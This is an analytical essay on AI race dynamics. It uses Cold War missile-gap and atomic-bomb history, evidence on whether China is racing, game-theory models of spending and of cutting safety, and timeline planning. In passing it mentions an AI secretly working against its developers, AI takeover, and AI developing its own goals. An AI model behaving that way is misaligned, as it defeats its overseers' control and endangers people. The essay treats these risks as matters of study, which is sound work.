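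Money influenced the forecasts too. In August 1960 the Air Force, which had its own missiles and bombers to pay for, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The head of the CIA favoured 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The August estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but nobody could have worked that out from who stood to gain, since they had interests too: a smaller missile threat presumably weakened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget.

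New kinds of evidence ended the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 an American satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Neither source would have been enough by itself, because the early photographs were poor and a spy might be lying or mistaken.

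The estimates still came down slowly. In June 1961 the agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. In September Cabell told the president that this was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). The formal revision soon followed. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the new figure as 10 to 25 launchers, with 75 to 125 expected by mid-1963, a range that included the true number of 91. The Air Force dissented again, saying there were already about 50.

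By then the CIA also had a good explanation for the small number of Soviet ICBMs. The first model was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. Meanwhile, they had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and the Americans had counted these about right. The Soviet Union was therefore competing hard, but with shorter-range missiles rather than the ICBMs that Americans feared most.

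### Belfield's lessons

Haydn Belfield, who researches catastrophic risks, compared these two cases in 2022 because he feared a similar mistake about AGI. In both, clever and well-meaning people thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact decided not to compete. Belfield thinks their efforts brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps ten years and large ICBM forces by about five, although nobody can know how quickly either would have arrived otherwise. He concludes that experts should make sure they are really in a race, be careful when people insist on secrecy, and not give up their power too easily.

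Belfield wants people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint. The earlier calculation doesn't always require such high confidence. The actor needed 58% confidence when hurrying added 10 percentage points to its chance of winning, but it would need only 24% if hurrying added 20. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been about as bad as anything the Allied scientists could imagine, and in 1941 they had real evidence that Germany might get one. Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable on that evidence, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right at the time.

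How slowly the Allies learned the truth about the German bomb programme is harder to defend. An actor that can't wait to find out whether it is in a race can still start work and keep investigating. A correct report in the summer of 1942 would have arrived before most of the money was spent and years before the bomb was ready. The Allies might have carried on anyway, for use against Japan or because of the Soviet Union, but they would have had to argue for the project on those grounds.

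Belfield's cases all involve overestimating a rival because he was looking for races that were not real. His other examples include the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States built up more than 2,500 bombers after estimating that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range ones. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the model that caused most of the alarm. But governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, and a CIA memorandum repeated the old dates three weeks later.

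The Soviet Union and the West made opposite mistakes about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Since errors occur in both directions, always doubting that there is a race would work little better than always believing there is one.

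Belfield is right to warn about secrecy, but the main danger is keeping evidence from people who could test it. The Air Force had a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites that it did not share with the other agencies. The chairman of the joint missile committee, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it in writing. When analysts from all the agencies reviewed the evidence together, they found it unconvincing. But the error would have lasted longer without the satellite photographs and Penkovsky's reports, which were among the government's most secret material.

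The third lesson depends on the first. Scientists had power over the bomb project, which might never have started without their letters and could not have succeeded without their work. But in both cases the experts were among the people most convinced that there was a race. They included the analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and the sense of urgency at RAND was intense. Experts who refuse to join a project, or threaten to leave it, can stop a mistake only if they have checked the facts better than the officials have.

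Belfield relies partly on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, for the story that the June 1961 estimate revealed only four Soviet ICBMs. The records show that the June estimate was 50 to 100, that September's was 10 to 25, and that the figure of four came from later analysis. The check was therefore slower and less conclusive than the story suggests, and officials had to make decisions while the estimates were still changing.

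### Whether China is racing

In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke disputed the claim, common among Americans who want to speed up AI, that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence first. Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders wanted companies throughout the economy to use AI, to move China beyond cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. They think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it.

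More recent documents mostly fit this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh, notes that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

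Reporting from autumn 2026 gives a similar picture of the government's aims. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), a column from the same month, found that Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI escaping control. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing along "other axes of progress", partly because of limits on what their industry can do.

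There is contrary evidence, some of it new. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The dominance doctrine relies on this process. Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, and that this could change quickly.

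In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning makes it harder to argue that nobody important in China thinks superintelligence is possible, but a government that fears losing control of AI has reason to avoid a race as well as to win one. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that safety should be the top priority. Four days after the *Qiushi* warning, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though neither government gave much detail.

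It seems likely that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but that its government has not begun a sprint to superintelligence. This conclusion deserves less confidence than so many sources would usually justify, because the articles in The Wire China and Transformer draw on overlapping research, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Public plans may also leave out a secret programme. But analysts can look for the chips, electricity and hundreds of researchers that a large one would need, just as 500 missiles would have needed construction workers.

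The sceptics' argument also depends partly on China's shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong manufacturing and plenty of data. If China stays out of the race because it lacks chips, a new supply could change its plans. Soviet leaders likewise built few of their first ICBMs because the missile was a poor weapon, then built many more missiles once they had better designs.

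Commercial interests have influenced the American debate much as service budgets influenced the missile forecasts. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government, warning intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The investment company Andreessen Horowitz later paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. Some of the people making these claims probably believe them, and the claims could be true even if everyone making them stands to profit. But officials should look for evidence that doesn't come from the companies.

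China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3% in October, the smallest on record. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which likes to show that American restrictions are failing, but ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described China as closing the gap. A 3% difference could represent a few weeks' work or many months', depending on the test, and published models are weak evidence of what each side has kept to itself.

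A small gap between the United States and China makes it more likely that speed would change who comes first, which supports the belief in a decisive race. But it is also evidence against a lasting lead, because the United States has not managed to pull away despite having more money and better chips. Nor does a small gap show that China is racing to superintelligence, since a country can stay close behind by copying what works.

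### Whether a lead would last

Coming first did not settle the competition in either ICBMs or atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States had a successful one, and also put the first satellite into orbit. But by 1961 it had deployed only four ICBM launchers, while the United States had about 40. The Soviets' early success had left them with a clumsy first design, while the Americans put several newer ones into service. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project.

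AI could be different if it greatly speeds up research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it seems likely that technology will advance by a century's worth in a decade if countries keep building more powerful AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. A country with weapons ten years more advanced than its rival's might have an enormous advantage, even if the rival was catching up as fast as ever.

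But the follower might not stay a year behind. A trained AI model is a file, and a rival who stole a copy would get most of the benefit of years of work at once. If there is a 5% chance each month that a rival steals the leader's best model, the leader has a 54% chance of avoiding theft for a year and only a 29% chance of avoiding it for two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, an actor could do more to lengthen its lead by improving its security than by working faster.

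Some races could be decisive despite the threat of theft. If AI research became fast enough, the leader might need only a few months to win, and a stolen model could be out of date by the time the thief had enough chips to run it widely. But a leader that didn't notice the theft might go on taking risks to protect a lead it had already lost.

Imitation is slower than theft but harder to stop. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published models that set the standard for openly available AI, and that American companies have changed their plans in response. Anyone can study these models and build on them. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case restrictions on chips can delay rivals but not stop them permanently. A country that published its best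 models would also give up the secrecy that a decisive lead requires, although a follower has less to lose from openness than a leader.

Even a leader that kept its technology to itself would still have to turn it into power. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which now protects the weaker side. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat a strike on the weaker side's nuclear forces. His argument is most persuasive for a lead of a few months, because new weapons need factories, tests and trained crews. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might make nuclear forces easier to protect in some ways.

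Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think people can't predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They define superintelligence as having powers that humans have usually ascribed to gods, so asking the question may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their argument should lower confidence that countermeasures would work, but it should lower confidence in victory just as much, because the leader of the race would be relying on an AI that it could not understand either and might not be able to control.

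Belief in a lasting lead could also help to end it, because the more decisive a lead appears, the harder rivals will try to stop the leader from using it. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear state would start a war over something as abstract as AI research, but think it might take great risks if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratory. Such a state could steal the technology, sabotage it or threaten to attack.

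A lead in AI would therefore be decisive only if research sped up greatly, the leader kept its models secure, and it used them before rivals could respond. All of this could happen, but each step is uncertain. The belief in a race also depends on several uncertain claims. Someone who is 80% sure that a rival is racing, 80% sure that coming first would settle something lasting, and 80% sure that speed would change who wins should be only about 51% sure of all three, if the beliefs are independent. That is below the 58% needed to justify hurrying in the example.

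### What to look for

An actor should decide in advance which observations would change its mind, because afterwards it is easy to fit almost anything into an existing belief. Silence from Germany and empty photographs of the Soviet Union both fitted the fear of a secret programme. For AI, the following would be useful evidence:

| Belief | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is racing | Its best researchers stop publishing; its government gathers computing power into one project; spending approaches 0.4% of national output a year, the peak for the Manhattan Project | New chips go mainly to ordinary businesses; its leading companies keep publishing their best models; it accepts inspections |
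| Coming first settles something lasting | The leader's advantage grows as AI takes over research; rivals fail to match a new capability for years | Rivals match new capabilities within months; spies steal important models; cheap countermeasures work in tests |
| One's own speed changes who comes first | Independent estimates put the two sides close together; the rival keeps its pace when one's own side accelerates | The rival speeds up in response; chips or electricity limit progress more than effort does; one side is far ahead |

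## Deciding how much effort to spend, and when

Economists often use the Tullock contest, a model named after Gordon Tullock, to study spending in races. In this model, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A laboratory that spends $3 billion against a rival's $1 billion has a 75% chance of winning, and neither gets its money back.

Suppose the prize is worth V to each of two rivals. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to gain

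V × x/(x + y) − x.

A competitor should keep spending until another dollar adds no more than a dollar to its expected winnings. If its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, this happens when V × y/(x + y)² falls to 1, where V is the value of the prize, x is its own spending and y is its rival's. If both rivals reason this way, each spends V/4. For a prize of 40, each spends 10, wins half the time and comes out 10 ahead on average.

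Each rival can expect to gain less as the number of rivals grows. If n rivals compete for a prize worth V, their total spending is V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 40, three rivals spend a total of 26.7 and ten spend a total of 36, which leaves each of the ten with an expected gain of 0.4.

The model assumes that effort strongly influences who wins. A more general version raises each side's effort to a power r before calculating the shares. Each of two rivals then spends rV/4, where V is the value of the prize, as long as r is no more than 2. With a prize of 40, each spends 5 if r is 0.5, when luck matters more. If r is 2, each spends 20, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. An actor that is unsure whether its own speed changes who arrives first should therefore spend less, however large the prize is.

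In a Tullock contest, spending affects only who wins. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 40, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both cut their spending from 10 to 5, each still wins half the time and gains 15 on average instead of 10. But either could gain 16.7 by raising its spending to 9.1 while the other stays at 5, so the cut needs enforcement. In a real race, the extra money also brings the technology sooner, so it isn't all wasted.

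### Overvaluing the prize

Now suppose one of the two rivals believes the prize is worth 100 when it is really worth 40. It might have treated a possibility as a certainty. If there is a one-in-three chance that the race is decisive and the prize is worth 100, and otherwise the prize is worth 10, the average is 40, but a rival that feels certain the race is decisive will plan for 100. Or it might have counted the whole value of the technology without subtracting the 60 it would still get by coming second.

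If the other rival knows about the mistake, it will spend a little less than before, because it has less chance of winning. The table gives each side's spending and its average gain, using the true value of 40:

| Beliefs | First actor spends | Second actor spends | First actor's chance of winning | First actor gains | Second actor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
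| First believes 100, second believes 40 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 71% | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Both believe 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | −5 | −5 |

The side that wrongly believes the race is decisive wins 71% of the time, so its record will seem to prove that it was right to spend so much. The spending still leaves it worse off, though its rival loses more. When both sides make this mistake, both would have done better to stay out of the race.

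A reputation for conviction has some value. If the rival knew nothing about the believer's mistake and went on spending 10, the believer would spend 21.6 and gain only 5.7. Frightening the rival into spending less raises the gain to 8.2, but the believer would have gained 10 by valuing the prize correctly. In a two-sided contest like this one, overvaluing the prize never helps an actor whose rival values it correctly.

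Undervaluing the prize hurts an actor as much as overvaluing it does. An actor that values the prize at 16 when it is worth 40 also gains 8.2, because it saves money but wins only 29% of the time. Its rival gains 20.4. So an actor that cares only about itself should worry about both errors, while anyone who cares about both sides should worry much more about overvaluation.

People also overspend when they know exactly what a prize is worth. In a 2013 review of 30 laboratory contests, Roman Sheremeta found that median spending was 72% above the equilibrium. At that rate, each side in the example would spend 17.2 and gain 2.8. People seem to overspend partly because they enjoy winning. In one of Sheremeta's earlier experiments, about 40% of the players spent money on a contest with a prize of zero.

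### Level, ahead and behind

A Tullock contest happens all at once, but in most races the competitors can see how they are doing and adjust. Economists worked out the consequences in models of patent races, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces back to Glenn Loury and others. In Loury's 1979 model, each firm makes one investment at the start, which fixes its chance of making the discovery in any given month. When more firms enter, each invests less, but the discovery tends to come sooner. No firm is ever ahead in this model, because one that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday.

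In later models, firms can build up a lead. A small example, loosely based on Christopher Harris and John Vickers's work from the 1980s, shows the main results. Two rivals each need two breakthroughs to win a prize of 100, and a Tullock contest decides who makes each one.

It is easiest to start at the end. If both have one breakthrough, they are fighting over the whole prize, so each spends 25 and can expect to gain 25. If one has a breakthrough and the other has none, the leader gets 100 by winning the next contest and falls back to a level position worth 25 by losing it, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because catching up would merely bring it to an expensive fight that it might lose. The spending works out as follows:

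| Position | One side spends | The other spends |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthroughs yet | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| One side ahead by one | 14.1 (leader) | 4.7 (laggard) |
| One breakthrough each | 25 | 25 |

Rivals put in the most effort when they are level near the finish. Once one is ahead, the laggard nearly gives up, and the leader eases off because it has little left to fear. The leader still spends three times as much as the laggard and wins 87.5% of the time.

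Harris and Vickers found a similar pattern in 1987 for longer races with uncertain progress. In their 1985 model, progress is certain, and a firm that can't win drops out at once, leaving the other to carry on almost as if it had never had a rival. Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues found in 1983 that even a tiny lead could make the laggard drop out, unless it could leapfrog the leader. The United States leapfrogged the Soviet Union with its newer ICBMs.

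These models suggest that rivals' beliefs about their positions affect how hard they try. An actor that thinks it is hopelessly behind may stop, while one that thinks it is slightly behind will spend more. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production probably backfired because they persuaded Americans that the United States was losing a race it could still win. A gap of a few per cent between the best American and Chinese AI models is close to the point at which the theory predicts the most spending. A larger American lead might calm both sides, as Anthropic hopes, if China saw no way to steal the technology or leapfrog the United States.

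A laggard that spends less may be no less dangerous, because it has more reason to gamble on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players who fell behind tended to take more risks. They cite Daniel Zizzo's 2002 study as one of the few experiments on repeated patent races. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found only partial support for it, because players responded to their positions much less neatly than the theory predicts. An actor can use the theory to guess when a rival will push hardest, but the laboratory evidence gives it little reason to count on a lagging rival dropping out.

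### Dividing effort between an early and a late finish

An actor seldom knows when its race will end. If the race will end in two years, the actor should put its people to work on the current design. If it will end in ten, the actor will do better to train more people, build better tools and investigate ideas that may take years to produce results. Since it can't be sure which, it has to divide its effort between the two.

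The best division of effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the effort they put in. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance of success, so an extra day's work adds half as much once the total has doubled.

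Let p be the probability of an early finish and k the leverage of early work, meaning how much more a doubling of effort achieves if the finish is early. The best share of effort for the early case is then

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

Each case should get effort in proportion to its probability times its leverage. If an early finish has a 30% probability and three times the leverage of a late one, it should get 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the effort. If the actor becomes 90% sure of an early finish, that share rises to 96%, which leaves only 4% for a late one.

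Raising the early share of the budget from 56% to 96% adds less than one doubling to the early effort but removes more than three and a half from the late effort. If the true chance of an early finish is still 30%, the actor loses about 3.6 times as much as it gains, even after allowing for the leverage. The change is worthwhile only if the true chance is above about 61%. An actor that feels more urgency than its evidence supports could therefore do itself a lot of damage with what looks like only a moderate change to its budget.

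Cotton-Barratt used similar reasoning to compare safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that useful work was about 1.5 times as easy to identify in the early case, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable despite the lower probability.

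Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work later, so the amount keeps growing until the technology arrives. The late problem has longer to benefit from this growth, and work on it came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs were very uncertain, since most of the medians came from only five people. The lowest guesses for all three numbers in the first model would have given 0.12 instead of 3.3, and the highest would have given 153. The calculation is better evidence for taking both cases seriously than for giving either one priority.

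In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out the reasons for doing different kinds of work at different times. The main reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness. People can't see distant problems clearly, so they may spend years on the wrong one, or on something that later tools would have made easy. He thought research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. But training, changing direction and recruiting are worth more early, because their benefits last longer or grow. An hour spent recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of work.

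Ord concluded that people worried about catastrophic risks should spend the next decade mostly on building their abilities and numbers, and leave more direct research for later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and his plan depended heavily on when AI would arrive. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027 instead, anyone who followed the plan will have had only a few years for direct research. The growth was probably still useful, since the researchers it produced can work on the problem now.

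By March 2026, Ord was advising people in *Broad Timelines* not to plan around any single date. His median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three years away to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AI soon, gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-thirds chance of being wrong.

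Ord thinks governments do far too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that planners should give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk have gone further and are relying on it. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and very different public opinion about AI. A plan that depends on today's connections and technology might be useless by then.

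A reader who replied to the forum version of *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should still concentrate on the early case. The reader puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. They add that early scenarios are more dangerous and easier to prepare for, and that work on them tends to be useful even if AI comes later, while work on later scenarios is less often useful if AI comes early.

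The last of these claims can change the answer completely. In the example with a 30% chance of an early finish, suppose a fraction t of the early work also counts if the finish is late. The best share for the early case becomes 56% divided by (1 − t). If a quarter of the work carries over, the share is 75%. If more than about 44% carries over, the actor should put everything into the early case, even though the finish will probably be late. Much technical research probably carries over this well, but an emergency plan written around the current government probably doesn't, and neither does a team that has put off all its training.

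The best way to divide effort also depends on who is doing or funding the work. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note that compares automated AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, finds that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on 2027. Funders may do better to aim for around 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in a year or two. The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if the transition came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by up to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. The estimates come from two people who describe many of their numbers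 as guesses.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior official shouldn't both bet on the shortest timeline, because they have very different opportunities. It makes sense for a government or a large company to prepare for several finish dates, but each person in it can specialise in one.

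### Plans for AI that arrives soon

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published an essay called *What's the short timeline plan?*. He thought AI might be able to replace leading AI researchers by about 2027, and was worried that nobody had published a detailed plan for this. His two minimum goals were to stop rivals from stealing the most important models and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers. Most of his proposals were things companies could start at once, such as better security and closer monitoring of how models reason. He left more ambitious research for a second layer of the plan, as the theory would suggest if little time is left.

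AI companies instead plan to wait until AI can do much of the research and then redirect some of that work to safety, during a period that Robert Wiblin and the researcher Ajeya Cotra call "crunch time". Waiting has advantages, because the companies will know more about the problem and have far more labour to put into it. But Wiblin notes that none of them has committed to redirecting any particular fraction. In the two-breakthrough example, rivals spend the most when they are level near the finish, so the companies would have to give up effort when it was most valuable for winning. Without an advance commitment, many would probably redirect less than they now intend.

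The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has published longer plans, including *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and proposals for regulating American developers in August. Its forecasts have changed quickly enough to make planning difficult. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt somewhat more confident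 in them.

The forecasts changed a great deal in less than three months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, probably, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman researcher sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

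Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined set of tests at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the speed-up from AI was about 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

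The estimated speed-up of 1.9 is quite uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. At 1.1, AI would have added only about 8% to the pace of progress. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but it removed the detailed evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

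Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's own forecasting model had also given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The model may have been wrong, METR's measurement may have been too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, and they have some support. Extending the recent rate of progress, without further acceleration, leads to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Their other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, though several rely on the same METR report or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The forecast should make planners think an early finish much more likely, but it doesn't justify planning only for that.

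Suppose a planner with threefold leverage raised the chance of an early finish from 50% to 80% because of the November forecast. The best share for the early case would rise from 75% to 92%, and work for the late case would shrink by more than two-thirds. If the next forecast went the other way, the planner would want much of that work back. The planner can usually move money back within a few months, but rebuilding a closed training programme or research team may take years, so it is sensible to move the money first and wait for a second piece of evidence before closing anything.

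An early finish is also not in itself a reason to race. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their forecast that developers should urgently pause or slow down, because companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe and China could probably steal the method for training it. Someone who believes the race is decisive could draw the opposite conclusion from the same dates. Both have reason to do their most important work now, but to decide what that work is, they also need to estimate the size of the prize and the risk of disaster.

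### Exhaustion, training and lost options

Ord describes AI preparations as a race that could turn out to be "a sprint or a marathon". Treating a marathon as a sprint can leave a team exhausted before the end. Suppose a laboratory director can get 20% more work out of the staff for a year, after which they slow down to 20% below their normal pace. If the project needs 18 months of normal work, they will finish in 16.5 months, six weeks sooner than at their normal pace. If it needs 30 months, they will finish in 31.5, six weeks later than at their normal pace. Large technical projects often take much longer than their managers expect, so sprinting makes more sense once the end is clearly near.

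Racing teams also tend to stop training people, often sooner than they should. Suppose a newcomer takes up a fifth of an experienced engineer's time for a year and then works just as well as the engineer. The laboratory loses 2.4 months of work during the year and regains it in the next 2.4 months. Leaving aside the newcomer's salary, the laboratory gains more work than it loses in any race that lasts longer than about 14 months, so even the director with an 18-month schedule should do some training. Waiting and then hiring a lot of people at once may not work. Ord points out that some research has to go through a long series of stages, each dependent on the one before, so extra people can't do the stages at the same time.

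Longer projects are harder to justify. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so a new book keeps about 80% of its value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin from July, he says a five-year project might lose between 20% and 50% of its value and still be the best choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. Under the November forecasts, the loss could easily be 80%. A five-year project would then have to be at least five times as good as the best quick alternative. Some treaties and new institutions might be that good, but most projects are not.

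Committing all effort at once also removes the chance to learn. Suppose an actor can commit 80 units of effort immediately, or spend 20 on a first stage and another 65 only if it finds that the race is decisive. If it is 50% confident that the race is decisive, the staged plan takes 52.5 units on average, 27.5 fewer than committing immediately. At 90% confidence, the staged plan takes 78.5, only 1.5 fewer, so even a short delay would make it the worse choice. As with checking, an overconfident actor will greatly undervalue this option.

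## Trading safety for speed when rivals do the same

The rule for how much risk to accept in order to win assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. But the rival's director faces the same choice as the laboratory director and may drop a test too. Economists therefore look for the Nash equilibrium to see how far both sides will cut safety.

Armstrong and colleagues offer one of the simplest models of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from full safety to none adds 1 to a team's score, which is two-thirds of the largest possible gap in capability between teams if μ is 1.5, but only a tenth of it if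 μ is 10.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, where e is enmity, because it gets s instead of the s(1 − e) it would have had from a rival's win. It therefore gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and making those wins riskier costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

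s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75. The risk of disaster is 25%, and each team has a 37.5% chance of a safe win. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50% chance of a safe win. But they can't sustain this without an agreement, because either team could gain by reducing its precautions slightly.

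### Knowing who is ahead

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows that it would probably lose at an ordinary level of safety, so it has few wins to spoil by cutting corners. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

which is x/2 in the example. A team with a capability of 0.5 takes only 25% safety, and even the strongest possible team takes 75%. Strong teams cut because the scores are now closer together. Since stronger teams take more precautions, scores range over 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the same small cut overtakes twice as many possible rivals. The risk of disaster doubles to 50%.

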